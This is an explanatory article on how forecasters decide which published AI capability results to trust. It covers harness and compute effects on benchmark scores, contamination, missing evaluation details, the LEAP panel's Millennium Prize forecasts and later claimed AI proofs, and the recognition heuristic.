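# How forecasters judge which AI capability results to trust

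## What a published AI result shows and what it leaves out

AI forecasters estimate, with probabilities or other numbers, what AI systems will be able to do and by when. They include forecasting tournament participants, experts who answer surveys, and analysts. Much of their evidence comes from capability results, which are published claims about what a system can do. Most of these are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Forecasters can rarely repeat the test themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust someone else's number.

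OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It also listed 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A forecaster who wants to use the 99.9% needs to know what the percentage measures, which games the model played, and whether it could have seen them before. The forecaster also needs to know who ran the test, which version of Astra played, what software connected it to the games, how much computation the run used, and whether the other two scores came from the same conditions.

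ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, answered much of this on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory. OpenAI mentioned its choice of software in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since both scores came from the standard software.

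The percentage compares a player's performance with a human baseline, rather than measuring the share of games solved. ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

### The basic terms

A model's harness, which many evaluators call a "scaffold", is the software, prompts and tools through which it takes a test. A self-reported score is one that the system's developer published. An independent rerun is a test of the same system on the same benchmark by someone else. OpenAI reported the 99.9% score, and ARC Prize also obtained it in an independent rerun.

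A held-out test uses questions that evaluators keep from developers and out of training data. This is meant to prevent contamination, in which test questions or answers appear in a model's training data and can raise its score without a matching gain in ability. OpenAI was concerned about contamination in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, but the models might have seen those vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI therefore built an internal version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, according to the launch table. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could a harder set of vulnerabilities, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

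### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts these dependencies into one equation. Slightly shortened, it reads:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the published score. $\theta$ is the underlying ability, which nobody observes directly and which may really be several abilities. $h$ stands for the way a particular benchmark turns ability into a score, and $\varepsilon$ is error, such as chance variation between runs. The remaining seven letters are the conditions of the test, and in Costa's full version $Y$ and $\varepsilon$ carry all of them as subscripts:

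- $m$ is the model. OpenAI ran ExploitBench on Astra without production safeguards, whereas the version it released refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks.
- $b$ is the benchmark and $v$ its version. OpenAI's launch table uses a subset of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, that works without internet access. Anthropic had reported OSWorld 2.0 scores from modified tasks and modified grading.
- $p$ is the protocol, meaning the prompts and the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, a change of harness alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results.
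- $r$ is the computing budget during the test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum.
- $j$ is the judge, or scoring procedure. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's own runs. Guessing would earn 25%. The model lost points because it did not put its answers in the required format.
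- $t$ is the date. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies of the launch page and found three scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the same mathematics benchmark within about a day: 87.8%, 78% and 83%.

Costa calls the equation an accounting identity and does not fit it to data. He uses it to make assumptions visible. A forecaster wants to know about $\theta$ but sees only $Y$, which can rise because any of the other terms changed.

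How much the budget matters depends on the harness. It made a large difference to Astra's score in one harness, but with OpenAI's memory features switched on, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. The effect of budget also differs between benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested leading models on seven benchmarks and found that raising the budget above typical published levels improved performance a lot in mathematics and cybersecurity, and far less on a health benchmark and two software engineering ones.

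Epoch AI's newsletter describes a trial of different prompts and sampling settings for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions and the differences were not statistically significant. A forecaster who sees two models six points apart on a test of that size should be cautious about ranking them.

### Why the full evidence is often missing

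Most leading developers keep their models closed, so outsiders can send them questions but cannot download them or inspect their training data. Outsiders often cannot learn how much compute training used, either. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, 19 of the 27 closed ones had no public estimate of training compute, including every closed release from 2026. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot test it at all.

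Keeping a benchmark's questions private protects it from contamination but stops readers from checking them. Epoch AI publishes transcripts of most of its own runs, but for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics, readers can see the models' work only on ten public questions.

Cost also limits which tests are run and how often. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses, and the costs it lists add up to about $358,000. Epoch AI relies on outside results for some benchmarks because running them itself would be too expensive. When it tested companies that host open models for its newsletter, it saved money by running GPQA Diamond four times per model instead of the usual 8 to 32.

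The model tested may also differ from the one released. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the saved copy of the model, its configuration, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. OpenAI warns that the models in its tests may give slightly different output from ChatGPT. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published scores for Llama 4 from an internal version of the model. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

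Publishers had much of the missing information but left it out. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a one-page summary for each of three models from public technical reports, release posts and developer pages.

| Detail | OLMo 2 (7B Instruct) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gemini Flash 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Often recoverable only from cited papers and benchmark sites | Missing for 6 of 11 benchmarks | Missing for all 13 benchmarks |
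| Prompting | Varies widely between benchmarks | Missing for many scores | Missing |
| Languages tested | English | Not stated; the reviewers pieced together 63 from the benchmarks | Not stated |
| Safety results | One average over six datasets | None found | A review mentioned, no findings given |
| Outside risk assessment | None found | None found | None found |

The Qwen row on languages shows how an omission can mislead. The release post advertised training in 119 languages, which a hasty reader could mistake for the number tested.

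Three models are too few to show how common such gaps are. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project with a similar name, covers 101,955 results from 30 organisations. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, it had entries from both the developer and an outside party. The developers' entries filled 0.0% of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result, and the outsiders' entries filled 16.6%. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database did not capture. Even so, the outsiders' figure is low enough that a forecaster cannot assume an independent score comes with the details needed to reproduce it.

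### Who publishes results, and what forecasters do with them

Developers publish rivals' scores in the same tables as their own, and they copy some of those rival scores from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, found that 22 took some or all comparison scores from other reports, while eight reran the comparison models under one set-up. Eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation. OpenAI ran Anthropic's models itself on one health benchmark, with an OpenAI model as the grader.

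Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test many companies' models under their own settings. Anthropic and Google both cite Artificial Analysis's index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Benchmark authors, such as ARC Prize, score systems on tests they built. Academics publish benchmarks and evaluations in papers, and analyst firms now publish them too. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis released a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank the newest models, including a successor to Astra. These groups seldom score the same model on the same benchmark. Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark in *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% have a score from only one party.

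A forecaster may plot past scores, fit a line, and estimate when it will cross some threshold, but this works only if the scores are comparable. A line from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on ARC-AGI-3 rises 55 points if both used the standard harness and 92 if the forecaster copies OpenAI's table. Scores from different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable either. The evaluation group METR estimates a system's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both an old and a new version of its test, and on a logarithmic scale he found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. With only seven systems, the exact figure is uncertain. A slope of one would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor and did not change the growth rate. At 1.206, a system with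 four times another's horizon on the old version has about 5.3 times its horizon on the new one. A forecaster who joined old scores to new ones would then mistake some of the change in the test for progress in AI.

People also use results as evidence about larger claims. AI Digest asked people in a survey to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track a worldview in which AI automates AI research and capabilities then surge. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli reports that the forecasters were about right on benchmark scores and that their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. He writes that this would naively suggest the world is roughly on track for 2030. But forecasters who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year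 of benchmark scores gave little evidence about which group was right.

Published results can also settle forecasting questions. One 2026 question on the prediction market Manifold resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, as of 31 December. People who bet on it are therefore predicting what Epoch AI will publish as well as how AI will progress. If Epoch AI revises its method, the latest official scores count, but the person who resolves the question may adjust them if their meaning has changed.

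### A strong system and a correct number

Each of these uses involves two easily confused questions, whether the system is strong and whether the number is right. The first is fairly easy to answer for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, because its score on the standard harness was about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Strength varies by test, though, and OpenAI's own launch table gave Astra 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's index and Fable 5.1 65.7. The answer to the second question depends on what the number is supposed to describe. The 99.9% score is correct for Astra with OpenAI's memory features, but comparing it with Sol's 7.8% gives a wrong measure of how much the models improved.

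A published score can also understate what a system can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra, explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, though it also uses these settings in its own products. ARC Prize uses a plain harness to treat all developers alike. Both scores can be correct, and a forecaster has to choose the one that fits the question.

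OpenAI's record gives a forecaster good reason to expect that its next model will be strong, but it helps much less in deciding whether to trust a particular figure. Forlini found that on launch day OpenAI's page first listed Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later, and by the next day as 4.2% again.

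## What forecasters rely on when they cannot check a result

Forecasters sometimes explain their numbers in writing, and these explanations are the most direct evidence of what they trust. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of them in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For this panel, known as LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has surveyed experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy since June 2025. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who made very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and FRI puts the same questions to members of the public.

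### A company's word on a mathematics problem

In its second survey, FRI asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, given between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave about 30% or less and another quarter gave about 81% or more.

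In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the world would see the solution within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Murphy and colleagues found that people with high forecasts frequently cited this statement and treated it as strong, concrete evidence. One of them called it "the elephant in the room" and quoted a news report that a team of 20 had been working in secret for three years. People with low forecasts generally omitted the statement or dismissed what companies say. One wrote that a solution seemed far off despite the predictions of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests".

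Because the project was secret, the panellists' only evidence about it was Hassabis's word and the press coverage. Many high forecasters also pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and rising scores on FrontierMath, and low forecasters replied that gifted school students solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques. One expert became much more optimistic after an OpenAI researcher announced that GPT-5 had produced new mathematics, though this too was a company employee's claim about the company's own model. Another cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. A mathematician on the panel relied on personal expertise and judged that current AI could not do this kind of creative work at all.

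The reasons people cited in these explanations may differ from the ones that influenced their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared high forecasts with low ones and did not count how many people mentioned Hassabis. Someone who already expected fast progress might have looked for support and found his statement, while someone who expected slow progress had little reason to mention it.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, panellist Dan Mayland, who also co-authored the LEAP paper, calls the statement the biggest factor in his forecast. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of both experts and superforecasters, and 80% for 2040. He says he ended up forecasting whether Hassabis is "a serious person" and how much his opinion is worth. He had expected other panellists to give the statement more weight, and he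 noted that anyone who never saw it would approach the question very differently.

Mayland gave just 2% for 2027, relying on the question's rules, which anyone could check without trusting claims about AI. FRI's question counts a problem as solved when the Clay Institute does. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution would therefore have had to appear before the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem already solved, the institute's decision came seven years after publication. The median expert still gave 2027 a 10% chance.

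Some experts distrusted company leaders because of their track records. Anthropic's chief executive had forecast that AI would soon do 90% of coding in the United States, which one expert called "a fantastic dud". Another recalled Elon Musk's years of disappointing promises about self-driving cars. A track record is better evidence of whether to trust someone than a vested interest is, because it shows how their earlier claims turned out. But people may remember failures more easily than successes, and Musk's record on self-driving cars is little help in judging Hassabis's claims about mathematics.

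Forecasters who trust the same source can also disagree about what its results imply. FRI asked panellists which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030, and some cited the growth in time horizons measured by METR, an independent evaluator. One used the trend to argue for the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or beats the best humans in most fields. Another used it to argue that AI would handle software tasks lasting weeks or months by 2030, and thought this fitted the moderate scenario.

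### How the Millennium Prize forecasts look now

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had solved the problem. It published a written proof and a version in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written as code. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. According to the proof, the flow can in finite time develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI says it has proved the two that amount to a disproof.

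Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, presented the result as settled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed, on 6 October, that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks that the code contains a solution and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

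A passing check in Lean is strong evidence, but it confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. By late November 2026, the Poincaré conjecture was the only problem that counted as solved, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Under the two-year rule, OpenAI's proof cannot count for FRI's question before September 2028, so the 2027 forecasts will almost certainly resolve as "no" even if the proof is correct.

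The proof's value as evidence of AI ability is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster told reporters that OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it became public, The Pioneer reports, but the company accepts that it may have improved its models partly with anonymised records of how the two mathematicians had used its products. For a forecaster, a model that found the whole proof on its own would be stronger evidence of ability than one that had learned from people already pursuing the same approach.

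More claims followed, and outsiders have checked them to very different degrees:

- **Yang–Mills.** On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the first half of this problem, which concerns the equations behind much of particle physics. A committee of five outside physicists, which OpenAI had convened, declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published the Lean code, about a million lines, but that the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.
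- **The Riemann hypothesis.** On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude, in code that he does not yet fully understand himself. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified it, whereas the newspaper's other article says nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the code states the right problem. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put his confidence in the proof at 98% or 99%.
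- **Navier–Stokes without an outside force.** Alpöge and Buckmaster posted this result on the same day. Both articles say that nobody outside the team has checked it, and part of the numerical evidence is still unreleased.

Hassabis's deadline passed around July 2026, and the six remaining Millennium problems were still unsolved on 1 September, when OpenAI turned its model on them. If OpenAI's proof holds, the breakthrough came about two months after his deadline and from a different company. In that case, his statement was a poor guide to what DeepMind would publish by mid-2026, but it was fairly accurate about how close AI was to mathematics of this kind. FRI had asked about any AI system, so relying on his statement probably moved panellists' forecasts in the right direction. Those who dismissed it were right that Hassabis had an interest. But the Clay Institute's president, who had no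 AI model to sell, now looks too pessimistic, and so does the mathematician who relied on personal expertise. One episode isn't enough to establish which kind of source is generally more reliable.

Small groups of forecasters elsewhere were also cautious. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* cited Hassabis's statement, so traders had seen it, but they mostly did not believe its timetable. They put the chance at 22% in December 2025 and 13% in March 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a harder condition, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

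### Forecasts that depend on what labs publish

The AI Digest survey for 2025 shows forecasters judging how labs would behave as well as what AI could do. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and they leaned towards early dates for human-level AI. They are therefore a poor sample of forecasters in general. They predicted the best score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

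| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Extremely difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
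| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |

RE-Bench scores are not percentages. Zero is the performance of the starting code and one is a baseline set by human experts.

Forecasters were further off on Cybench than on the other three benchmarks scored in percentages. Epoch AI's author guessed at two causes from the explanations a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some respondents stressed how hard the benchmark was and did not extend existing trends. Many thought labs would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench looks dangerous and invites scrutiny.

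That second belief can lower a forecast even when the forecaster judges the technology correctly. Suppose someone thinks the best model will be able to score 80%, but sees a 50% chance that no lab will publish such a score and the record will stay at 35%. The average of the two outcomes is 57.5%, close to the actual median forecast. This example is invented, since nobody recorded how respondents combined the two judgements. Forecasters should estimate ability and publication separately, because someone who sees only the final 62% can't tell whether it reflects doubt about what AI can do or about whether labs will publish their results.

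Forecasters expected the opposite on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that scores would climb quickly because labs tune their models for the benchmark, which Anthropic often listed first when announcing a model. The median forecast was too high. Epoch AI's author finds the arguments broadly sound and thinks forecasters as a group should not change much because of this miss. Still, on both benchmarks people relied on a plausible story about labs' incentives, and their forecasts erred in the direction that story suggested.

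Some survey questions depended entirely on a company's account of its own models. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas. The median forecast was 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI did raise that rating. Epoch AI's author thinks respondents may have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher risk, but gives more weight to another mistake, underestimating how much models could help non-experts. OpenAI removed persuasion, another of the four areas, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could settle that question.

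A forecast's accuracy can depend partly on which models were tested. The forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI's author points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had run them, which would have made the forecast too low.

Forecasters also tend to trust the starting figures that organisers give them. AI Digest first listed 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified and updated the reference figures several weeks later, after OpenAI's o3 had reached 71.7%. Some respondents' explanations still started from 55%. The survey also gave a baseline of $4.7 billion for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Respondents'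 median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The old baseline explains only part of the gap, because tripling $6.4 billion, at the upper end of the growth rates many respondents used, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

In LEAP, FRI similarly told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours in the United States, based on an early draft of a study. The newer draft gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters may not think to check a figure supplied in the question, even if they check a lab's claims carefully.

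### Claims that AI can match top forecasters

Forecasters also have to assess claims that AI can do their own job. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* introduced an update to ForecastBench, its benchmark of how well language models predict real events. The paper opens with a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two.

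Whether an AI matches human forecasters depends partly on which humans it is compared with. A reader of FRI's post objected that its main comparison sets a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd usually does better than its typical member, because individual errors partly cancel. Forecasts are commonly scored by their squared distance from the outcome, where lower is better. If five people give an event probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and it happens, their scores average 0.11, but their median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. An AI that scored 0.10 would beat the average person and lose to the crowd, and a headline could accurately use either result.

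The AI's score in the comparison depends just as much on how it is set up. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a tournament for forecasting bots in autumn 2025. The top five bots with added software for tasks such as research beat the same models without it by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so by the review's estimate, good software adds as much as around nine months of model progress. The review also recommends combining several forecasts and adjusting them afterwards, which gives the AI some of the advantage that a human crowd has.

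Testers must also decide whether to use questions whose answers are already known. These tests are quick because nobody has to wait for events. But contamination is a risk here too, since the model may have seen the answers in training, and a web search can turn up pages written after the event. The model then appears to predict an outcome that it remembered or looked up. Tests on questions that are still unresolved avoid this problem, but their results arrive more slowly and may describe a model that developers have already replaced.

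The organisations best placed to judge these claims have something to gain or lose from the answer. Good Judgment Inc certifies superforecasters and runs forecasting tournaments, which could lose value if a cheap model proved equally good. Metaculus collects forecasts from people and could lose some of its purpose for the same reason. FRI depends on superforecasters for its panels, but it also built ForecastBench, which attracts more attention if models are catching up. Readers can ask whether the questions were still open, whether the comparison was with one person or a crowd, and what software the model used. If the publisher answers these questions, its name matters much less, and readers don't have to guess how far its interests influenced the result.

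### How researchers choose between models

People who choose AI models for their work face a related problem, since they also see many scores they did not produce. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public rankings of models by score. Seven said they relied mainly on recommendations from peers. One estimated that recommendations determined 90% of their use. Overall, participants trusted peers most, then independent evaluators, and the companies selling the models least.

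Some defaulted to well-known providers. One researcher picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular with colleagues in the lab. This resembles what psychologists call the recognition heuristic, which is to judge a recognised option better than an unrecognised one. A peer's advice can also be hard to separate from a brand's fame, because colleagues may themselves have started with the name they knew.

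Seven of the eight participants knew that companies can tune models to do well on fixed benchmarks, and one brought up the version of Llama 4 that Meta had submitted to a public ranking. They still found rankings useful for narrowing down options. All eight preferred rankings based on user votes, partly because these seemed closer to real use, although five said that someone could manipulate the votes. Several waited weeks or months before trying a new model that had just reached the top.

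These numbers are uncertain. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited participants through one university department and personal contacts, and one researcher conducted all the interviews and the analysis. Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The interviewer showed participants examples, so some of their distrust may have formed during the conversation. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. For example, the number of participants who chose models through trial and error is seven in one place and four in another.

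Forecasters differ from these researchers in ways that limit the comparison. A researcher can try a model on their own task in an afternoon and stop when it works well enough, so colleagues with similar tasks are a sensible source of advice. A forecaster may need to know whether a score is 62% or 82%, often for a model that nobody outside the company can use, and a colleague's good experience can't establish which is right. Tournaments also score forecasters on accuracy, which gives them a reason to check details such as the Clay Institute's rules. The interviews therefore make it plausible that forecasters use peers and brands as shortcuts, but they do not show how often this happens or how much it changes a forecast.

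### Separating a lab's name from its result

None of the studies above showed forecasters the same AI result under different lab names. Hassabis's statement combined a famous name with inside knowledge and a deadline, so we can't tell from the LEAP explanations which of these persuaded people. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers could give every forecaster the same score and test description, attribute it at random to one lab or another, and ask how likely an independent rerun is to come within two points of that score. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the name. To find out whether the name helped or misled forecasters, the researchers would also need to know how well each lab's earlier scores had held up in reruns. Without such an experiment, research on how names affect other kinds of judgement is only indirect evidence about forecasters.

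## When a familiar name is a good guide

Psychologists have found that what people infer from a familiar name can be surprisingly accurate in some settings. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe asking about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has the larger population. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all of the Germans, who knew far less about American cities. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half did not recognise San Antonio. That sample is too small to prove much, but *The recognition heuristic* (2011), Gigerenzer and Goldstein's review of the first decade of research, reports a similar result from a later BBC radio programme. When the programme asked listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee is larger, 65% in New York correctly chose Detroit, against 82% in London.

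Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the rule behind such answers the recognition heuristic. If you recognise only one of two options, you infer that it has the higher value on whatever you are judging. "Recognise" here means only that you have come across the name before. The Americans could not use the rule for San Diego and San Antonio because they had heard of both.

### From a city's size to a recognised name

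Recognising the name San Diego is a clue that the city is large, even though few people who recognise it have looked up its population. Goldstein and Gigerenzer argue that large cities appear in the news more often, so people come to recognise their names. The same could work for a quantity that outsiders cannot see, such as a university's endowment. A rich university tends to get more coverage, so having heard of it is indirect evidence of its wealth.

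To test the explanation, they counted articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. They did the same for American cities, using the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

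| Correlation between | German cities, *Chicago Tribune* | American cities, *Die Zeit* |
|---|---|---|
| Population and number of articles | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Number of articles and share of people who recognise the city | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Population and share of people who recognise the city | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Recognition followed coverage more closely than it followed population. Essen and Dortmund are large, but they got little coverage in Chicago, and their recognition rates there were low.

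Publicity affects the middle step of the chain, how often a name is mentioned. Anything that increases mentions without changing the quantity of interest makes recognition a worse guide to that quantity. Goldstein and Gigerenzer point out that a firm can therefore spend money on advertising instead of on improving its product. Their example is the clothing company Benetton, whose advertisements by Oliviero Toscani used shocking images, such as a man dying of AIDS, and conveyed nothing about the clothes. Toscani claimed the campaign lifted Benetton's name recognition into the world's top five, above Chanel's.

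The researchers also made unfamiliar city names familiar in the laboratory. Sixteen Munich residents answered questions about American cities once a week for four weeks, repeatedly encountering names they had not known before. In the last week, some questions paired one of these names with a completely new one. Participants chose the city from the earlier sessions as the larger one 74% of the time, although they had learned only that it existed. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. That drop is weak evidence because the sample was small and the result only just passed a lenient statistical test, but the preference for names they had already seen was large.

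The rule's accuracy depends on its recognition validity. Among pairs where a person recognises exactly one option, this is the share in which the recognised option has the higher value. If the rule would give $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, its validity is $R/(R+W)$, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measured it for 20 people in Berlin and found 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.87 for the 20 largest French cities and 0.68 for the ten largest American banks. Of these three, the banks are the most like AI companies, and their validity was among the lowest of the ten topics in the study.

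Recognising a name can be a good guide to one question and almost useless for another. Rüdiger Pohl (2006) found that recognition of Swiss cities had a validity of 0.86 for population but 0.51 for distance from the centre of Switzerland. His participants seem to have noticed the difference, as they chose the recognised city in 89% of the population questions but only 54% of the distance questions.

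### How knowing less can help

Imagine a quiz that repeatedly draws two AI labs at random from a list of $N$ and asks which has the stronger model. You recognise $n$ of the labs. Your recognition validity is $a$, and your knowledge validity, the chance that you answer correctly when you recognise both labs, is $b$. If you recognise neither, you guess. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's formula for the expected share of correct answers is:

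$$f(n) = 2\,\frac{n}{N}\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,a \;+\; \frac{N-n}{N}\,\frac{N-n-1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \;+\; \frac{n}{N}\,\frac{n-1}{N-1}\,b$$

Each term multiplies how often one kind of pair comes up by the chance of answering it correctly. With 20 labs there are 190 possible pairs. Suppose you recognise ten labs, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$ (both invented):

| Labs you recognise in the pair | Number of pairs | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers |
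|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Neither | 45 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| Both | 45 | 0.6 | 27 |
| All pairs | 190 | | 129.5 (68%) |

A friend who recognises all 20 labs has to use other knowledge on every pair and gets 60% right. You do better despite knowing fewer names, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer call a less-is-more effect.

In the formula, this effect occurs whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. Suppose your friend had never heard of one of the 20 labs. No pair would contain two unknown labs, so your friend would never have to guess. They would answer the 19 pairs involving the unknown lab with accuracy $a$ instead of $b$, and the rest as before, so the total would go up if $a$ is greater than $b$. If $a$ is no greater than $b$, and $b$ is at least 0.5, your friend's accuracy can't exceed $b$ on any type of pair, so forgetting names never helps.

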